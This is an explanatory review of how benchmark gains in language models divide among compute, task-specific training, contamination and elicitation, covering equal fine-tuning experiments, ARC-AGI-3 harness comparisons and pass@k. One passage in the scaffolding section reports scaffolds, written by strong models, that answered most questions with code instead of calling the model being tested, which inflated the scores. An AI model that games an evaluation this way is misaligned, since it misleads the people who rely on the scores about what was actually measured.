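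Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that leading models had trained on the problems of AIME 2025, which was held in February 2025. They compared models' AIME scores with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems. If the logits of both scores rise linearly with log compute, the two logits are also linearly related to each other. The comparison therefore doesn't require knowing any model's compute, so it can be used for closed models.

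All the models came out after MATH-500, so leaked MATH-500 problems could have affected any of them. Leaked AIME 2025 problems could only have affected models from after the competition, and the researchers set the dividing date at 6 February 2025. They fitted this equation:

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × R

R is 1 for models released after that date and 0 for earlier ones. The key number is γ, the amount by which newer models beat the AIME score that their MATH-500 score predicts. For example, if older models that score 90% on MATH-500 average 40% on AIME 2025, and newer models with the same MATH-500 score average 48%, then γ is about 0.33.

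The researchers used 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fell in the range both groups shared. They found a positive shift with a p-value of 0.15, which means a shift at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time if there were no real shift. They concluded that there was no clear evidence of inflated scores, but that modest contamination was still possible.

Even a clear shift would have been hard to interpret. Newer models had more reasoning training, which may help more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500 and so produce a positive γ without any leak. A real leak could also be hidden if newer models had seen more MATH-500 problems than older ones, because their predicted AIME scores would then be too high. Some models in the newer group had probably finished training before the competition took place, which would dilute the effect of any leak. Because γ is an average, a few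 badly contaminated models might barely change it.

### When the trend itself is wrong

A residual is only as reliable as the trend it is measured against. If most of the models used to fit the trend had seen some of the test questions, the fitted line would be too high. A contaminated model could then have a residual of zero, while a clean model fell below the line. If larger models had also memorised more of the questions, the line would be too steep, and part of the effect of leakage would look like an effect of scale. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for contamination.

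Contamination can also flatten a trend. When Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to an older version of the leaderboard, extra compute brought little or no improvement by the third period on any test except MMLU, a general knowledge exam. They take this as a strong sign that the tests were too old or badly contaminated. A small model matching a large one on those tests would therefore be weak evidence about the value of scale.

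A trend across models from different years is also subject to the confounding that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe, and can attribute to compute gains that came from training on test-like tasks. Mertens and colleagues adjust their trend for release period, but this removes only the improvements shared by all developers. Giving every model the same task training before the test addresses the problem more directly.

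The main obstacle for the newest closed models is that companies do not disclose training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes estimates for many models, but its team wrote in a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute data is much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. An estimate that is too low by a factor of 14 would by itself produce the whole residual of 0.9 in the example above. A figure for pre-training alone also leaves out reinforcement learning, which can require substantial compute.

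Some subjects may have no usable compute trend. Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to leading models with known compute, many of them closed. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, clearly rose with compute, but scores on MATH Lvl 5 and a mock version of AIME showed no such pattern. A residual from a compute trend would therefore mean very little on those two math benchmarks.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

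The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. With A for a model's ability, D for a benchmark's difficulty and s for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, the formula is:

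predicted score = σ(s × (A − D))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit does not use compute or release dates. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch now uses 41 benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

Researchers can use the index to find scores that are out of line with a model's general level. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. That is reasonable, though leaked programming tasks would also push the SWE-bench score above the prediction.

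The index can also replace a single test score in a compute trend. Ho and colleagues plotted ability against the natural logarithm of compute within three Llama families. They left out distilled models because their teachers' compute was not counted. The slopes were 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging about 0.17.

These differences are large enough to change the sign of a residual. If a new model has ten times the compute of its predecessor, the average slope predicts a gain of about 0.39 units on the paper's scale. A model that gains this much is about 0.11 above the Llama 3.1 trend and 0.07 below the Llama 2 trend. The same uncertainty affects the paper's estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The central figure is a factor of six per year, with a range from one to 50.

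For closed models, people mostly plot the index against time instead. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The difference suggests that reasoning methods contributed substantially. But reasoning models differ from the others both in their post-training and in how much computation they use to answer, and the index does not separate the effects of these two differences. A new model on the time trend may have reached its score through scale, data, elicitation or a mixture of them.

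Using many benchmarks protects the index against a leak in one of them, but developers can still optimise for many at once. Epoch AI warns that this can make the index overestimate a model's capabilities, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. On the index, the best open-weight models in 2026 have been about four months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch notes that the true gap could be larger.

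A better scaffold can also raise a model's index, even if its parameters stay the same. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from outside sources, which generally do not use the same scaffold for every model.

A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives the example of human test-takers, most of whom score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but near chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can represent both. A highly specialised model may therefore get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, and a large gain in that field may hardly change its index.

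## Giving every model the same task training before comparing them

A model may beat the compute trend because it was trained more on the kind of task in the test. Outsiders usually can't measure that training, but they can train every model heavily on the same kind of task and check whether the lead remains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using MMLU (the general knowledge exam) and GSM8K (the school math word problems).

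They compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained later. Around that date, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that might amount to training on the test task, such as including instruction data in Qwen's pre-training text and using benchmark scores to choose the training text for Gemma and Llama 3. Developers can also automate the choice of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a classifier that finds documents resembling benchmark examples, so developers can keep the best-matching 10% of tokens.

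### The newer models' lead at equal compute

The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy and C is its pre-training compute. The constant r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options. Below the threshold c, models guess and extra compute makes no difference. Above it, each unit of log C adds α to the accuracy. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute. The equation assumes that this lead is the same at every scale.

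Newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems with solutions for GSM8K. Three passes through the math set total about 600 million tokens, or 0.2% of what the Pythia models, the oldest large group in the sample, were pre-trained on. After fine-tuning, the gap on each test was 0.5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many older models rose from chance level by more than ten points, while most newer models gained little.

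The extra training also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model was near chance. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve. Models released since November 2023 had raised the best score at each level of compute, but the extra training shrank that improvement about sixfold. Llama 3 8B is still a practical advance because it roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train, and is far cheaper to run.

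### Two ways to recreate the gap

If task training explains the newer models' lead, older models given that training should gain a similar lead over versions without it. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger pre-November 2023 models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads were slightly larger than those of the newer models, as one would expect if some of the newer models had little task training. When both the copies and the originals then received the full fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

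The researchers also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and GSM8K score. Its accuracy was 73.9% before the older models were fine-tuned and 52.5%, close to chance, afterward.

The other check changes the test instead of the models. ARC Challenge (grade-school questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use a cloze format, in which the model never sees a list of options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. MMLU lists the options, and the model answers with a letter. The researchers rewrote ARC and HellaSwag in the MMLU style, and MMLU in the cloze style. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models at equal compute.

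| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column before fine-tuning are statistically significant. The questions and correct answers are the same in the multiple-choice and cloze formats, so if newer models had memorised the answers to ARC, they should have led in the cloze version as well. Their advantage is in picking a letter from a list, which they could have learned from practice with other multiple-choice questions.

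A model might have memorised just the letter of the correct answer to an MMLU question, which would help only in the multiple-choice format. This could account for the MMLU row, but it is a strained explanation for HellaSwag, because the researchers wrote the multiple-choice version themselves.

GSM8K has no multiple-choice format to vary, so this check can't rule out leaked answers there. The equal fine-tuning gives some indirect evidence against leakage. Training on other problems would not teach older models the GSM8K answers, so if newer models led because they had memorised those answers, part of their lead should have survived, unless the fine-tuning set contained close copies of the test questions.

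### Jumps that move to smaller models

The same experiment is also relevant to emergent abilities. The threshold c marks the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. The researchers paused the older models' fine-tuning at several points and refitted the threshold each time. The last column shows how much of the variation in MMLU scores a straight line in log compute, with no threshold, explains.

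| Task examples seen | Threshold on MMLU (FLOP) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The threshold fell by a factor of more than 20, from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to about the scale of Pythia 410M. On GSM8K it fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP after training on 320,000 examples. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found that, on both tests, fine-tuning moves the jump to weaker models and more fine-tuning data moves it further.

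This explanation differs from the one based on all-or-nothing scoring. The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability a model assigns to each option. Probably, small models know some of the answers but can't yet handle the multiple-choice format, and larger models pick up that format from ordinary text. If so, a small model's chance-level score is poor evidence that models of that size lack the knowledge.

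### Whether the extra training could hide a real advantage

The paper's appendix sets out what the causal claim requires. At equal compute, and with some simplification, the newer models' lead is:

lead = ψ + γφ

φ is the extra task training that newer models received, γ is the effect of a unit of task training on the score, and ψ is the direct effect of a later training date, which covers every other improvement, such as a better architecture. Fine-tuning is supposed to bring all models to the same level of task training, so that γφ disappears and any remaining lead is ψ. The estimates of γφ are 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The estimates of ψ are −0.4 on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K data are therefore still compatible with a direct effect of up to about 6 points in either direction.

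The levels become equal only if practice stops helping after a certain amount and the fine-tuning reaches that amount. Otherwise, the newer models would keep their head start. The researchers' evidence for this assumption is that the older models caught up, but interpreting that result requires the assumption. Still, a remaining head start would favour the newer models, and they showed no lead, so a failure of this assumption would not hide an advantage.

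A more serious concern is that 600,000 worked problems teach mathematics as well as a format. If the newer models had learned more mathematics from better general text, the fine-tuning could make up for what the older models lacked, and the scores would converge even though the newer models' advantage was real. This is less plausible for MMLU. Wang and Heckel (2026) note in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the MMLU training set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, which would teach a model little of the law or medicine in the exam. The case that format practice explains the gap is therefore stronger on MMLU than on GSM8K, where the gap was larger.

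Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. At the standard learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), accuracy fell for the newer models Qwen 2, Gemma 7B, Olmo 7B, Olmo 1.7 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the researchers used a lower rate for these. They also ran a check on MMLU in which each newer model got the best of five learning rates and the older models kept their original ones. This moved the estimate from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones. They did not report the same check for GSM8K.

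Models still perform differently after the same task training. After fine-tuning, compute and the date term explained 99% of the variation on MMLU, so larger models still did better. On harder tests, newer models also kept part of their lead.

| Test | Lead before (points) | Lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

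The leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH Lvl 5 remained statistically significant. The researchers suspect their fine-tuning data did not match these tests well enough. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while the training questions mostly had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, equal fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to a non-significant 1.6, which supports their explanation for that test. They ran no similar check for MATH Lvl 5, the hard mathematics test on which the *Prescriptive Scaling* boundary later moved upwards. Newer models may simply have been better at hard mathematics.

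### Rankings after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

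They also ran the same kind of principal component analysis as Ruan and colleagues. The first component accounted for 70% of the variation in ordinary scores and 86% after equal fine-tuning, and models' scores on it rose with pre-training compute. Some of the apparent differences in models' strengths may therefore come from the task training their developers gave them. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a blog post about the paper, calls the cause of the smaller components an open question. Most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests and none involves programming, so a wider range of tasks might well have shown more than one kind of ability.

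The paper has good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't create the agreement artificially. Before fine-tuning the models, the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), but for instruction-tuned models the agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51). The choice of benchmarks may also have increased agreement slightly, because the researchers excluded six on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

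The adjusted ranking shows which model will probably do best after further training. The ordinary scores are a better guide for someone who wants to use a model without further training, since a model that already handles the task is more useful to them.

### Models trained with reinforcement learning

The newest of the 56 models dates from June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models. The 2024 results held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models from the same period, but those models were not trained with the large-scale reinforcement learning that developers now use.

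Wang and Heckel used a different method to give small reasoning models the same preparation before comparing them. They first applied reinforcement learning to each model on a single problem with a known answer, to teach it the format. They then continued training on the test's own questions without using the correct answers. Each model attempted each question 32 times, and training rewarded the attempts that agreed with its most common answer.

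In the original papers, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat it by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared after all the models received the same task training. In a pair of 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the starting model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, while its fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. To check that models were not just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained several on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

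Their conclusion that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning is stronger than the experiment supports. The preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the result shows that a short run can replace much of what the earlier training did. It doesn't show whether either run improves reasoning. The original gaps also rely on published scores, and a starting score of 0.6% suggests the model's answers were in a form the scoring program could not use. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a much stronger model's outputs, kept its lead after the preparation.

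The choice of training data also matters. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 worked examples from each of four public collections, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their own method needs no such collection, but it relies on majority voting, which does not suit programming because two correct programs can look quite different. They also did not test the method on agents.

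None of these studies includes a frontier model, and some companies do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune theirs. Cost would be a problem even with full access. Fine-tuning the 56 base models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, which was affordable because a small amount of task training was enough to equalise them. If a newer model's lead comes from a very large reinforcement learning run, giving an older model the same training could mean paying for most of that run again.

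## Changing the prompt, tools or budget while the model stays fixed

Testing one model under two sets of conditions takes far less compute than retraining a collection of models. In an elicitation ablation, the tester keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes one test condition, such as the prompt, a tool or the number of attempts. In the physics example, the obvious ablation is to give the 2024 model the 2026 test conditions. If it solved 45 problems instead of 12, then 33 of the 59 points would have been available without a new model.

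If an old model passes a test with a new prompt, its earlier failure was not due to a limit of its weights (parameters), as long as the prompt or tools did not supply an ability the model lacked. Failure with every prompt tried so far is less conclusive, because a better prompt may still exist.

### Chain-of-thought prompting on BIG-Bench Hard

The standard historical example is *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, by Suzgun, Scales, Schärli and colleagues (2022). They picked 23 tasks from BIG-Bench on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. They then tested existing models with two prompts, each containing three solved examples of the task. One prompt's examples gave only the answers, and the other's also showed the reasoning.

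With the answer-only prompt, OpenAI's Codex model averaged 56.6% and beat the average rater on 5 of the 23 tasks. With worked reasoning, it averaged 73.9%, above the raters' 67.7%, and beat them on 17 tasks. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model fell short of the raters on at least 12 tasks because of the answer-only prompt.

The prompt also changed the apparent effect of scale. On several tasks, larger models scored no better than smaller ones when they had to answer immediately, but scored better when they could write out their reasoning first. Someone who saw only the answer-only scores would have concluded that scale doesn't help on those tasks.

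Kazemi, Fatemi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* to replace BIG-Bench Hard, which no longer separated leading models because the best ones scored close to the top. The prompt now matters less because reasoning models write out their working without being asked. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain. To change how much a current model reasons, testers usually adjust its reasoning-effort setting. For agents, the scaffold matters far more than the wording of the question.

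### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Human testers could solve every game. The score depends on both the games a player solves and the number of actions it takes compared with a human baseline.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on a private set of games. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down between actions. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction)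 so that the model can build on its earlier work.

The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, because each is the best result for its harness. The full results allow a comparison at equal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
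| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter, plausibly because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work the game out again, and more effort per move partly makes up for the loss. Extra spending can't explain the adapter's advantage, since at maximum effort the adapter run cost about $17,300 and the Standard run about $26,100.

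The 99.9% figure is good evidence that Astra can solve these games with the features OpenAI provides, and therefore that its weights didn't limit it to 62.7%. It doesn't show which feature helped, because the adapter changes both the reasoning and the history. The 62.7% figure is the one to compare with other models' Standard scores, though the same conditions may handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available, and a model trained to rely on written notes might lose less when the harness discards everything else.

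Many public comparisons mixed the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had done the same. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI had already run a similar ablation on Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus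 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

Together, the two experiments suggest that both the harness and the model contributed a great deal. Sol reached only 38.3% with features much like those that took Astra above 96% at every effort level. The sets of games differ, but this probably doesn't explain Astra's lead, because in the official harness Sol did better on the public games than on the hidden ones.

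Later models have also scored above 97%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and, in November, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list doesn't give the harness for each row, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results may come from either harness. The entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which can only be an adapter score. Comparing that score with Claude Opus 5's 30.16% from July could therefore repeat the mistake people made with Sol.

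### Scaffolds for programming tasks

Harnesses also affect scores on coding benchmarks, not just games. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Many announced improvements on that test are smaller than these differences. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do.

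Keeping the model fixed is also harder when another company runs it. Epoch tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting services, and each model's score varied by service. Some services cut answers short or returned empty ones. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so its low, medium and high settings all performed the same. A tester who changes the prompt and the hosting service together may credit the prompt with a gain that came from the service.

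### When the scaffold supplies the ability

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. They tested the scaffolded model on four sets of questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. They gave each strong model a labelled sample of 195 questions, 5% of the total, and let it revise its scaffold any number of times before they ran the final version on the full set.

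Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8%. Over 57 scaffolded runs it averaged 76.3%, and the best run, with a scaffold written by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini's score also rose by 17 to 22 points when it wrote its own scaffold, which means much of the gain didn't require a scaffold from a stronger model.

Qian and colleagues read all the scaffolds and recorded which of twelve techniques each one used. Runs with special handling for negated questions, such as those asking for the least likely option, averaged 78.2%, against 69.3% for runs without it. Runs with a checking step averaged 67.9%, against 77.5% without. The researchers call these comparisons associational because the techniques tend to occur together and the builders chose which to use. For example, a weak builder may add a checking step because the rest of its scaffold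 works badly. Isolating the step's effect would require removing it from a finished scaffold and rerunning the test.

Some scaffolds in the study contained code that answered questions directly, without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In one run, a scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question by code or fixed rules and scored 87.9%. In another, GPT-5.5's scaffold answered 99% of the questions that way and scored 90.3%. Across the runs with records of how questions were answered, scores tended to be higher when code or rules answered a larger share (a correlation of 0.72).

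Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolding mainly recovers ability that the weaker model has but doesn't reliably use. That may be true of scaffolds that tidy up the model's answers or break a question into steps, but it can't be true of a run in which the weaker model answered none of the questions. That run's score measures how well Opus 4.7 can turn a set of questions into a program.

Written instructions can also give a model knowledge. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a software company's announcement, reports a score of 96.42 on the public games for Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had manuals written by GPT-5.6. The result shows that Gemini can follow the manuals, but gives little idea of how well it would work out the games on its own.

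It therefore matters who wrote the material. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then separate programs for combat and for moving patrols. Astra wrote these tools during the test, so they are evidence of what it can do when it has a computer. ARC Prize still treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

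A tester can check how much of a score comes from the scaffold by putting a much weaker model into it, or by replacing the model with random answers. If the score hardly falls, most of it comes from the scaffold. Web access needs a separate check. Epoch warns that an agent with a search tool may find the original dataset, or a site that reposts parts of the problem. An audit of the model's training data would not reveal these leaked answers, because the model gets them during the test.

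### Measuring a gain in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general knowledge test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues put gains from different techniques into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a higher score when it uses some technique. C′ is the compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without it. Then:

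CEG = C′ / C

A CEG of 5 means that the technique is worth as much, on that test, as five times the training compute.

One of their examples concerns verifiers, models that rate candidate solutions to a mathematics problem so that the system can submit the best one. Lightman and colleagues had trained one verifier on whether the final answer was right and another on whether each step was right. Checking each step raised the score by about 8 points. With the first kind of verifier, a model with about 200 times the training compute scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a 200-fold increase buys 20 points, and the amount of compute that buys 8 points is:

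CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The straight line is based on only two models, so the estimate is rough. Davidson and colleagues could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model of about 6.7 billion parameters with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on those tests is more than 20.

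The table gives one example of each of their five types of technique.

| Technique | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 1× |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Over 9 on several tests | 10× |
| LATS, a search-based agent | Scaffolding | Over 10 on programming | About 80× |
| Verifier rating 100 solutions | Choice of solution | Over 26 on mathematics | 200× |
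| Training on a larger model's explanations | Data | About 10 on a range of tests | 1× |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance by as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some by as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other people's papers rather than running their own experiments. Those papers may have featured the tests where a technique worked best, and Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

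A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also applies only to the test it was measured on. Toolformer had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement in translation. More pre-training would usually help on many tasks, so a CEG of 20 on one test is a much smaller improvement than training a model with 20 times the compute.

A CEG depends on how much compute helps as well as on how much the technique helps. If a score barely rises with compute, even a small improvement converts into an enormous CEG. Fine-tuning combined with majority voting gave Minerva a CEG of 1.2 million on hard mathematics problems, which Davidson and colleagues treat as a sign that the straight line fits badly. If an unaided model can't do the task at any size, as with agents that carry out chemical experiments, the CEG is meaningless. A technique's CEG also varies between models, and Davidson and colleagues found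 smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in newer ones.

### Pass@k and reinforcement learning

Extra attempts are the simplest form of elicitation. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021) gave the usual way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The tester draws n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. Then:

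pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

"n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those picks that contain no correct attempt. With 10 attempts and 2 correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The tester averages pass@k over all the problems.

Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can do so, but for a student who asks for one answer to a physics problem, the relevant measure is pass@1.

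Pass@k is central to an argument about what reinforcement learning does. A base model might solve each of ten problems on 5% of its attempts, then after reinforcement learning solve six of them on 80% of attempts and the other four never. Its pass@1 would rise from 5% to 48%, while its pass@100 would fall from over 99% to 60%. The trained model would be far more useful to most people even though it could solve fewer of the problems.

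*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better when k was small, and the base models overtook them when k was large. In one comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four that the trained model did not solve in any attempt. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more reliable at finding answers the base model could already reach.

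One objection is that a model can succeed by luck when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most, so guessing doesn't explain everything. Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more widely in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at large k. A language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how well it detects flawed solutions.

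Another reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew least on tasks the starting model already did well.

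Yue and colleagues have good evidence that much of the improvement from the runs they studied was in reliability, but they haven't shown that reinforcement learning can never add abilities. The ProRL results are a reason to think it sometimes does. Both sets of experiments were far smaller than the runs behind current frontier models. The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more reliable also becomes less clear as the base model's success rate falls, because the ability to solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts matters only to someone who can check 1,000 answers.

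### Making the two conditions comparable

An ablation with frozen weights can still mislead if one condition gets better treatment than the other. The most common fault is a weak baseline prompt. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini without a scaffold scored 41.2% on 600 two-option questions. Random guessing would give about 50%, and a shortfall that large is very unlikely to be luck. Either the plain prompt led the model into a consistent error or the scoring program missed many of its answers. Every scaffold enforced the answer format, and most also required step-by-step reasoning. The study has no baseline with only those two simple changes, so nobody can tell how much of the average 27.5-point gain they would have produced.

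The best prompt also differs between models. For example, base versions of Qwen2.5-Math do better without a chat template. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore favor some models over others. It is fairer to put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each condition.

The LATS agent uses about 80 times as much computation per answer as the model alone, so comparing it with a single attempt mixes the effect of its search method with the effect of the extra computation. A fairer baseline would use the same amount of computation to run the model repeatedly and choose among its answers. Where that is impractical, testers can report the score at several budgets, as ARC Prize did when it published costs for every effort level.

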